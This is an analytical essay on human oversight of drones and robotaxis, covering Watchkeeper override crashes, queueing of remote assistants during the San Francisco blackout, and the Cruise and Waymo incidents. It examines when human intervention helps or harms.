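For almost a minute, the computer guided the aircraft accurately down the slope while its status read "on ground". At 7 m, when it should have begun to level the aircraft off, it skipped to the steps that follow a landing.

The crew could still abort after selecting master override, but this gave little protection because the dive lasted only about a second and a half. They could have aborted at any time in the minute before the dive. The timeout caution appeared again, but they had selected the override to get past that caution.

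The first two approaches are useful evidence for the system-alone test, because the aircraft, software and cloud were the same and the drone survived both times. WK006 should also have had more than seven hours of fuel left. The case therefore passes the test if the drone could have landed safely before the fuel ran out. That was likely but not certain, because the weather improved only slightly in the next hour and forecasters expected fog to persist or return. The case also passes the on-the-spot test, since no competent pilot on board would have pushed the nose down 7 m above a runway.

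The inquiry named three causal factors: the use of laser heights at the connect point, cloud at that point, and flawed software. It classed selecting master override as one of 11 contributory factors, meaning that it made the accident more likely. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) also put the software first. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the first two approaches, when all three causal factors were present and the aircraft flew away. But it emphasises the fault that most needed fixing, because the software could register a landing in mid-air whichever crew was on duty.

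### What crews knew about the override

WK006's crew had checked for weather limits before flying and found none that prohibited the flight. The technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, and its operating documents gave no cloud or visibility limits for landing. Thales had restricted its own landings in cloud at West Wales since 2013, but had not told the Army crews at Boscombe Down. The manual and the crew's reference cards also differed on the low-cloud procedure and on when to apply overrides.

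The Army had made one override a normal part of landing in cloud, but had not given crews enough information to judge what a broader override would do. The captain had 92 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper and the pilot had 48. After the first abort, they made a small mode error. They sent the "land" command again, expecting the aircraft to resume its approach, but it turned back towards the start of the landing route.

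The captain also felt pressure to land. The crew had a slot from 15:30 to 16:00, sunset was at 16:43, and the ground team was out of practice at working in the dark. The crew thought air traffic controllers were becoming agitated, although recordings did not support this. WK006 was the only aircraft due to land, so the controllers would probably have extended the slot. The officer who had authorised the flight was in the container but was not wearing a headset, and could not fully discuss the problem with the crew.

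The inquiry considered master override premature because the crew could have kept the aircraft in the air, asked for advice or waited for better weather. By the break-even rule, an override makes sense only when the aircraft's automatic action is more likely to end badly than the override. The aircraft had hours of fuel left, so another abort would have done little harm. If the tank had been nearly empty, master override might have been the better choice, even though the landing would have been just as dangerous.

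The Ministry of Defence had also missed an opportunity to fix the software. In February 2015, after WK031 crashed, investigators issued safety advice about the software. The project team treated the issue as a capability problem instead of a safety problem, because it expected any similar crash to happen on the runway and thought the same weather unlikely to recur. Thales suggested several changes, including a physical sensor on the wheels and different touchdown logic under master override. The team then waited for the inquiry's findings, while Thales waited for the team's instructions. The ministry published the inquiry's report, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), nine months after WK006 crashed.

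The two crashes call for somewhat different changes to the override. WK031's crew already had an override that matched their concern, so the system should have discouraged them from adding a broader one. WK006's crew had no specific override for the timeout and needed an explanation of it. A message that the computer had registered a touchdown at 100 m would have shown them that the aborts were protecting the aircraft.

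### WK050: the engine cut at 40 feet

The third crash, which didn't depend on an override, happened in June 2018 after WK050 landed too far along the runway near Aberporth in Wales and veered off it. The computer did not register the landing and began an automatic go-around. The pilot cut the engine when the aircraft was about 40 ft (12 m) up, and it crashed. The redacted inquiry report (Ministry of Defence, 2019) identifies the engine cut as the cause.

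WK050's computer had the opposite fault and failed to detect a real landing. The time limit that had twice saved WK006 may also have triggered WK050's go-around, because it applies whenever an aircraft doesn't reach the rolling stage in time.

Cutting the engine is a reasonable way to stop an aircraft rolling across grass, but doing so after the aircraft has taken off again removes the power it needs to climb. Although the pilot wasn't answering a question, the command seems to have gone out of date in the same way a remote assistant's answer can.

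The sequence of events alone doesn't prove that the pilot acted on old information. The pilot's displays may still have suggested that the aircraft was on the grass, but if they already showed it climbing, the pilot misread or misjudged the current situation. Delay would then explain less of the error, and a faster display might not have prevented it.

Whichever it was, the crash passes the on-the-spot test, because a competent pilot on board would have felt the aircraft leave the ground. It probably passes the system-alone test too, because the aircraft, left alone, would have continued its go-around, as WK006 had done twice without difficulty. The comparison is imperfect, since WK006 was already in the air when it aborted, while WK050 had just run off a runway and might have damaged itself.

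WK006's crew selected master override four minutes before the final approach began, so they suppressed aborts whose causes had not yet arisen. An override that covered fewer faults, or expired after one attempt, would have limited the harm. The same question arises with AI agents, where designers must decide what one answer from a human assistant may switch off. Narrower overrides would not have prevented the WK050 crash, because its pilot gave a specific command that took effect immediately, when the aircraft was no longer in the state that made the command appropriate.

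The computer could use a separate measurement, such as whether the aircraft is gaining height, to decide whether to refuse an engine cut. This would be a better check than the landing computer's own judgement of whether the aircraft is on the ground, which was wrong in all three crashes. At Aberporth, a rule based on that judgement might have prevented the cut at 12 m, but it would also have blocked one while the aircraft was rolling across the grass.

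### The rescue at Lydd

The UK's civil air accident investigator, the AAIB (2021), describes a case in which an operator saved an aircraft by intervening. On 29 December 2020, a Tekever AR5 drone was circling over Lydd Airport in Kent before landing when both engines stopped. A pilot standing beside the runway took control by radio and landed it undamaged.

The likely cause was a data error on the aircraft. The autopilot received the ignition setting as a number 50 times a second, and any single value above a threshold would stop both engines, so one wrong bit could be enough. A similar error in a rudder command would have had little effect, because a correct value would have arrived 0.02 seconds later. But the AR5 had no starter on board, so it could not restart its engines in flight.

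The pilot outside expected the aircraft to leave its circle. He saw its wings level, as they should, but its nose dropped further than usual, and he realised he could no longer hear the engines. He moved the throttles, got no response, and switched to a mode that let him steer while the autopilot kept the aircraft stable. He started steering 17 seconds after the shutdown command and switched modes 11 seconds later.

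The crew in the control station found out more slowly. They first noticed that the aircraft was off its expected track, then that it was low, and finally that both engine speeds read zero. None of them reported seeing or hearing an alarm, and the station kept no record of whether one had gone off. The commander told a colleague to have the outside pilot take over, not knowing that the pilot already had.

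The outside pilot had the advantage of seeing and hearing the aircraft directly, so he did not need to work out whether a display was wrong, as the pilot at Nogales had tried to do. He also tested his explanation before acting on it by moving the throttles, which could not make a failed engine worse. Taking over carried little risk because the autopilot could not restart the engines, so he was not interrupting a recovery that might have worked without him. At Aberporth, by contrast, the pilot's command stopped an engine that was powering the aircraft away from the ground.

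Being close to the runway would not have been enough on its own, since external pilots had crashed many Pioneers and Hunters while watching them directly. The Lydd pilot had extensive experience with large model aircraft. Under the operating plan, he already had a controller and the job of stepping in. He had to watch closely for only a few minutes, when he expected to be needed. A colleague in the control station read out the aircraft's speed, which he could not judge accurately from the ground.

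The outcome also depended on luck. A few minutes earlier, he could hear the drone at about 700 ft but not see it, and the commander had brought it down to 600 ft, below the cloud. If the engines had stopped over the English Channel, the drone would have been out of range of his controller.

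## From 2003 to 2026: one operator for many vehicles

The pilot who saved the drone at Lydd was watching one aircraft when it needed help. Robotaxi assistants share a whole fleet, and in February 2026 Waymo had about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. This works only if few cars need help at once.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can operate effectively at once. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed estimating it from two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. Each robot takes up a share *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the operator's time, so the number of robots that would fill all of it is

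*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

If each robot runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 11, because ten others can run while the operator deals with one. The same calculation applies to a user supervising several software agents.

The formula can make a bad design look good. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also warned that interaction takes more effort as fan-out rises, because the operator has more robots to keep track of.

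Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with groups of eight people who raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the average number moving at any time served as the measure of fan-out:

| What the robot could do | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Head straight for its goal and stop at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
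| Bounce off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plan a path around obstacles it could sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same person could therefore run one or two robots, or nine, depending on the robot and the maze. Olsen and Wood had first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this overestimated how long people would leave them. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and gave them short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Even these results probably overstate how many robots one person can run, since the simulated robots never crashed and a neglected one only lost time.

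### Adding the waits

A vehicle that needs help may have to wait before anyone starts to give it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this wait (*WT*) to the formula:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If the robot in the earlier example waits an average of one minute for attention, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6. Part of the wait may be time in a queue behind other vehicles, and part may be time when the operator has lost situation awareness and not noticed that the vehicle needs anything. The operator also needs time to regain an understanding of each vehicle's situation after switching to it. Cummings and Mitchell counted this as part of interaction time because they couldn't tell from their records of mouse clicks when the operator had regained that understanding and started solving the problem.

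In their experiment, 12 people, most of them serving officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person used one of four versions of a planning display in 30-minute sessions with either 7 or 13 events that forced a change of plan. Interactions took an average of 82 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. For the busier sessions, including the waits reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

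The worst result came from a display that highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate attention, and they couldn't effectively control even four. The most automated display armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and its users still lost 36% of their predicted capacity. Only three people used each display, so the exact ranking could easily change in a larger experiment.

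A robotaxi that detects a problem and requests help avoids most of the largest wait. Most of the remaining wait is time spent in the queue for an operator.

The number of vehicles at which an operator's performance falls varies across studies. In simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person could control from 1 to 12 aircraft. When 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight, their performance and situation awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles. A similar experiment with 42 students didn't confirm the earlier estimates.

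For remote assistance, the number of simultaneous requests probably matters more than the number of vehicles. In their roadworks experiment, Colley and colleagues also varied the number of cars from one to four, with all requests arriving at once. With more cars, operators missed more requests and cars spent more time neglected. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. Neglect was lowest at every number of cars when the operator chose among paths the car suggested, so a better interface can help an operator handle somewhat more requests. But four simultaneous requests were already highly demanding in pilot tests, and an assistant with 43 cars can avoid that load only if the cars seldom send requests at the same time.

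### A queue that works until everyone asks

Suppose that 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so that together they clear 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask once every 50 minutes, 60 requests arrive each minute and about 30 assistants are busy at any time, or 43% of them. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance declined significantly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time, so these assistants have ample room. (With the 4,488 cars Waymo had by the end of November 2026, the same 70 people would be busy 64% of the time, though the company has presumably hired more.)

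Chance alone would almost never overwhelm this office. If the cars' requests are independent of each other, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about eight, the square root of the average of 60. A minute with 140 requests would be more than ten standard deviations above that average.

Sharing the cars also greatly reduces waiting. Aviation researchers call this *m*:*N* control, in which *m* operators share *N* aircraft. If each assistant had their own 43 cars, they would be busy 43% of the time when a request arrived, and the average wait would be about 22 seconds if answer times vary widely. When all 70 share the fleet, someone is nearly always free. However, the assistant who answers has probably never seen that car before. Research on pilots who control several drones attributes much of the extra workload and loss of situation awareness to switching between sources of information.

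Now suppose that a power cut puts out the traffic lights in one city and 1,000 cars request help almost at once. The last waits about seven minutes (1,000 ÷ 140). Sharing assistants between cities no longer helps, because every assistant is busy, and a car in another city that needs routine help joins the back of the same queue. Answering all 1,000 requests within a minute would take 500 assistants.

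The delays get worse if the cars keep driving and each one needs help at another dark signal five minutes later. The 1,000 cars would then send up to 200 requests a minute, more than the assistants can answer. The queue would grow until so many cars were waiting that new requests arrived only as fast as the assistants could answer them. By then, each car would wait nearly five minutes at every signal.

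In this example, the assistants work as fast as they do on an ordinary day. The estimate that they had ample spare capacity was wrong because it relied on requests being independent, when a single cause can produce hundreds of them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them.

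Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should go. On the day of a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage also caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

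Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that some signals failed as early as noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help, an average of nearly two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

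Those 1,593 stops overstate the effect of the backlog. Waymo notes that they include cars held up by ordinary traffic or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that it can't tell which cars needed help without an expert review. But Waymo confirms in the filing that cars waited at dark signals because assistants took longer than usual to answer.

The cars did not all request help at once when the lights went out, and the backlog came five hours later. This timing fits the second version of the example better than the first. Cars moving from one dark signal to the next could have produced the backlog, perhaps along with evening traffic and nightfall, but Waymo doesn't explain what changed at 5 p.m. It also hasn't published the number of requests, the number of assistants on duty that day or the longest wait, so outsiders can't compare its queue with the one in the example.

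Whether these stops were interaction errors depends on what the car would have done alone. A stop passes the system-alone test if the car would have treated the dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed in its turn, but not if its only fallback was to wait, because it would then have stayed there without an assistant too. The on-the-spot test is easier to pass, because a competent driver in the seat would have crossed when traffic allowed.

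Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. But the number of requests an outage can produce grows with the fleet. The earlier break-even calculation included only the wrong answers that result from unnecessary questions. In a backlog, each unnecessary question also delays help for every car behind it in the queue.

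The order of answers may matter as well as their speed. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith calls this speculation about the San Francisco case but points to images of robotaxis blocking one another. An assistant who takes requests in order of arrival may answer a car that can't move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

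Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and request help less often. This is a better remedy than hiring hundreds of people for a rare emergency, because it removes the reason so many cars request help at once. But it relies on the company recognising the blackout quickly, and more cars will cross dark junctions without a human check.

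It also deals with only one kind of emergency. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman, who argues that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. After an earthquake, the cars could need different guidance on every street, which a single label for the region wouldn't provide. Smith points out that if the mobile networks also failed, the cars would get no remote help.

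Shared causes have stopped smaller groups of cars before. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) reports that about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023, and that several pulled over during a storm in Austin, Texas, partly blocking traffic and a ramp.

### One blocked ambulance in Austin

A single car can cause trouble even when requests for help have not surged. In March 2026, a Waymo car making a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs the response from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He got into the car about 30 seconds later and talked to Waymo's staff while he switched off the automated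 driving and moved the car into a garage, which took nearly a minute. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and police say the delay had no serious consequences.

These times are for the officer's takeover. Nobody has published how long a remote assistant took to respond, so the case can't show whether the car was waiting in a queue.

A single ratio of assistants to cars for the whole fleet can hide a shortage in a specialized team. Waymo reserves work with emergency crews for its Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States. Axios reports that only half of the roughly 70 assistants on duty work there, so the team can have at most about 35 of them, or one for every 86 cars. An emergency could fill the team's queue while other assistants were free.

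### Should regulators set a ratio?

The companies say they need few assistants because most cars need little help. Waymo rejects the comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow each flight throughout. Its cars provide over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty at all times work 11,760 hours a week, which is about 34 rides per hour of work. Even if every ride needed one 30-second answer, the assistants would be busy less than 30% of the time.

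This is a good argument against judging safety by the ratio alone. A limit of ten cars per assistant would give the imaginary fleet 300 assistants and shorten the longest wait after the power cut from seven minutes to less than two. On a normal day, however, nine-tenths of them would be idle at any moment.

Critics reply that averages from normal days are a poor guide to emergencies. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for companies and officials to plan together for overwhelmed assistants, lost communications and blocked roads. Smith also argues that police and fire crews effectively subsidise the industry when they deal with its cars. A company that saves money by employing fewer assistants may leave some of the work, such as moving a car, to police officers.

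California's commission requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without help. The reports capture the effect of a long queue, however many operators are on duty, but the public usually can't see the figures because Waymo claims confidentiality for those in its quarterly reports. Waymo voluntarily released the count for the power cut, and told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rulemaking.

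The same question may soon arise on a larger scale with drones. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule to make flights beyond the operator's line of sight routine. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, it would cover uses such as package delivery and surveying, at or below 400 feet. The law required a final version by 7 December 2026, but *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review at the White House's regulatory office four days before the deadline. The disputes Ryan describes are about right of way and avoiding crewed aircraft, not about how many drones one person may supervise.

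The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the proposed regulations as performance-based, which generally means they specify a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. For remote help, a regulator could set the longest acceptable wait in a plausible emergency. If *K* vehicles ask for help at once and each answer takes *t* minutes, a company needs about *Kt*/*W* assistants to answer the last one within *W* minutes. For 1,000 cars, half-minute answers and a two-minute limit, that is 250 assistants. A company with 70 assistants could meet the same limit if its software handled the emergency well enough that no more than 280 cars had to ask.

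## 2023 to 2026: failures of remote help for robotaxis

A company with enough remote assistants can answer every request quickly, but a car may act before the answer arrives, or the answer may be wrong. A Cruise robotaxi acted before getting an answer in 2023, and Waymo cars acted on wrong answers in 2024 and 2026. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves, and some have crashed while doing so.

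### Cruise: a car that did not wait

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

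Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would have avoided her |
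| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance centre connects |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the car begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good |

The car's first mistake after the impact was to classify it as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side collision, and the car began to do so to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. But it had lost track of the pedestrian and failed to recognise her, although one of its cameras had her lower legs in view throughout. Its fallback therefore required it to move when moving was most dangerous. It might have continued for 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip.

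Only 0.05 seconds passed between the car's stop and its next movement. The remote centre, in Arizona, connected at most about three seconds later.

The dragging wasn't an interaction error, because nobody had intervened before the car moved. It fails the system-alone test because the system erred alone, but it passes the on-the-spot test because Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. In the earlier arithmetic, the dragging belongs to *M*, the errors that never reach an operator.

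Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after any detected collision, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation among the precautions that could have prevented the dragging. Blocking a lane for 40 seconds, about as long as the puddle request took in the German shuttle study, would have been a minor nuisance. Koopman suspects, however, that criticism of earlier robotaxi blockages had pushed Cruise towards a design in which the car moved at once.

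It is less certain that a remote operator would have given the right answer. According to an internal interviewer's notes, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. An operator who had seen that before the car moved would have had good reason to keep it still. But neither that operator nor a colleague who saw the car pulling over spoke to Quinn Emanuel, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not settle exactly what the remote team saw. The team also described the crash as a minor collision, which led Cruise to initially rate it as less severe.

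In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman imagines that the car did wait for permission, and that the operator told it to pull over and then missed the signs that it was dragging someone. Waiting lets an operator prevent harm, but it also lets an operator cause it. This case would have been an interaction error, because the car would have stayed where it was without the operator's instruction.

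The remote link was useful about eight minutes after the crash, when emergency crews used it to ask the Arizona centre to keep the car in place while they freed the pedestrian. A bystander had called the crews. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had called them, although the remote staff apparently knew that someone was hurt. At Waymo, this would fall to the Event Response Team, which is separately certified to handle the aftermath of collisions.

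California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video but had not pointed out what happened in it. The firm also found that poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly.

### Waymo: a red light taken for green

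In January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. Koopman says no injuries were reported, and cites a Forbes article for the remote operator's role.

This incident closely resembles the earlier invented example of a robotaxi at a red light. It passes the system-alone test if the Waymo car was waiting because it couldn't determine the colour and would have kept waiting without the command, but Koopman doesn't say what the car would have done. It passes the on-the-spot test if a driver in the seat could have seen the signal clearly, as drivers usually can.

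Koopman says the moped rider fell but does not mention any contact with the car. A car that checks advice only for an imminent collision can therefore follow a bad command and make someone fall without hitting anything.

Cross traffic can also indicate the colour of a light, even without a clear view of the signal. A moped approaching at normal speed suggests that its rider has a green, so a car on the cross street probably has a red. Nobody has established whether the moped in this incident was visible to the car or the operator in time. In Austin two years later, the behaviour of other drivers was misleading.

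### Austin: one question about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up children. It was a clear, dry morning. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction. The NTSB describes what happened next in this order:

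1. The Waymo car stops, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three human-driven vehicles pass the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sends its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human-driven vehicle passes, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
6. The Waymo car drives past the bus, whose stop arms are still out, and a vehicle behind it does the same.

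Nobody was hurt, and there was no crash.

Latency is an unlikely cause. The assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's link is fastest. The stop arms were out both before the question and after the answer, so the "No" was wrong from the start.

The reason for the mistake is unknown. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have been an answer to either part. The passing cars may also have misled the assistant, since drivers usually pass a school bus only when its signals are off. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask its question. That is plausible, but the NTSB has published only the order of events, not the reason for the question. If the passing cars both prompted the question and influenced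 the answer, the assistant was a less independent check than it seemed.

### Would the car have passed the bus anyway?

The Austin incident passes the system-alone test only if the car would have stayed stopped without an answer, and Waymo cars had a history of driving on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains a defect in software that Waymo began releasing on 20 August 2025. Waymo designs its cars to avoid obstructing certain vehicles, including school buses. After a change in how the software predicted what others would do, some cars stopped for a school bus, concluded without needing an assistant that they were obstructing it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way.

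Waymo fixed this between 5 and 17 November, so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a bus with its signals on. It told the regulator that the behaviour had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

If the fix worked in the Austin car, the car would probably have stayed where it was without the assistant's answer, which overrode the fix. A software update can change what a car concludes by itself without changing what it does when a person tells it the signals are off. However, the Austin school district reported further incidents that November, after Waymo's software changes. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports five. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which took 12 days to reach every car, but the regulator has since counted more incidents that happened after the rollout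 was complete.

The car stayed still that morning until the assistant replied, while other vehicles passed, which offers a little more evidence. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo cars also waited at dark signals when replies were slow. But Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an answer arrives, so this car might eventually have resolved the question itself, correctly or not. The incident more likely than not passes the system-alone test, though this is much less certain than for the crash at Nogales.

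The on-the-spot test is based on what a competent driver would have done, but five drivers at the scene did the wrong thing. This weakens any claim that being there would have solved the problem. It also shows that people often make this mistake, and a company could fairly argue that its assistant did no worse than those drivers.

But those five do not represent all drivers who meet a school bus, because the count from the video leaves out everyone who stopped and waited. A competent driver who had already stopped, as the Waymo car had, probably would not have set off in daylight while facing flashing lights and two stop arms. The last of the five drivers may not have judged the scene independently, since that driver followed the Waymo car past the bus. The incident therefore passes the test, which uses the standard of a competent driver, but it might not pass if the standard were the drivers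 who happened to be on East Oltorf Street.

### The investigations

The NTSB is still investigating the 12 January incident and similar ones in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It intends to determine a probable cause and issue safety recommendations. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put its release in 2027 or early 2028.

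NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 6 November 2026, this time a recall query, which checks whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

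A recall query can lead to another recall, but it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, which matter more than the total for understanding remote assistance. If the cars moved off by themselves, the incidents are further evidence that the Austin car did not stay put. If assistants answered the cars' questions wrongly in many of the incidents, the software fix could have worked as intended while the interaction errors continued. NHTSA has not published a breakdown of the incidents by cause. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has even marked their total number confidential.

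Waymo says it has made significant improvements, and St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company says it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than eight months without a violation would be. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without anyone issuing a citation. According to Waymo's recall filing, the first known case of the defect, on 22 September 2025, did not result in a citation.

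The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson. A pause would have meant fewer rides, but it would have removed the risk whether the error came from the car, an assistant or the exchange between them.

### Tesla: the operator at the wheel

Tesla's remote staff hit a fence in July 2025 and a barricade in January 2026 while driving its robotaxis, and another crash was reported in July 2026. Because the staff were driving, the cars did not have to decide whether to accept advice.

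The first two may be clearer interaction errors than Austin. If Tesla already applied its 2 mph limit for starting remote driving, each car had nearly stopped when the operator took over and would not have crashed if it had stayed there. A competent driver in the seat would also normally have steered around a stationary obstacle such as a fence or barricade.

Delay can cause a collision even with a fixed obstacle such as a fence, because the car is closer to it than the delayed picture shows. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car travels about 2.2 m in half a second. Poor judgement of distance is another possible cause, and the remote drivers in Las Vegas listed it among their main difficulties. Nobody outside Tesla can compare the two explanations without the company's latency figures.

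The speed limit reduces the harm from a collision, since a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph. But the limit does little to prevent contact in tight spaces, where a stuck car is most likely to need a remote driver. It would be safer if the car kept braking for obstacles while a person steered. If taking over turns off this automatic braking, it is a broad override like those Watchkeeper's crews used, and the operator loses a check when their own view is poor.

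### Why did the car accept the answer?

The Waymo car in Austin had cameras pointed at flashing lights and extended stop arms, yet it accepted that the signals were off. The NTSB has not yet explained why.

One possible reason is that the car asked because it was unsure. How much an answer should change its mind depends on how sure it was. Suppose the assistants are right 95% of the time, and take 1,000 situations in which the car thinks there is a 60% chance that a bus's signals are active. If the car's estimates are accurate, the signals are active in 600 and the assistants wrongly answer "No" in 30 of those. They are off in the other 400, and the assistants rightly answer "No" in 380. So 30 of the 410 "No" answers are wrong, or about 7%. The same calculation gives very different results for a more confident car:

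| Car's estimate that the signals are active | Chance they are active after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

A car should therefore accept the assistant's answer when its own confidence is low, but not when it is 99%. A system that treats every answer as final makes the car accept it in both cases.

If passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance of active signals is below about 1%. The car that started at 60% is still at 7% after the "No", so it should wait even though it believes the answer. With these numbers, a single "No" would justify going only if the car had already put the chance below about 16%.

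The calculation also assumes that the assistant is equally reliable whether or not the car has trouble interpreting the scene. If the same glare or bad camera angle misleads both, the assistant is most likely to be wrong in the cases that the car sends to the assistant, so the answer deserves even less weight.

A second possible reason is that the car checked the advice only for the risk of a collision. The path was apparently clear, and the car passed the bus without a crash. In its recall filing, Waymo said the sensors and functions that avoid collisions were fully working while its cars drove past stopped buses.

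The law makes drivers stop for a school bus because a child can step out from behind it too late for any driver to stop, and no sensor can see through the bus. Shepardson reports that on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The case did not involve a school bus or, as far as is known, a remote assistant, but it shows that a car can react quickly to a hidden child and still hit her.

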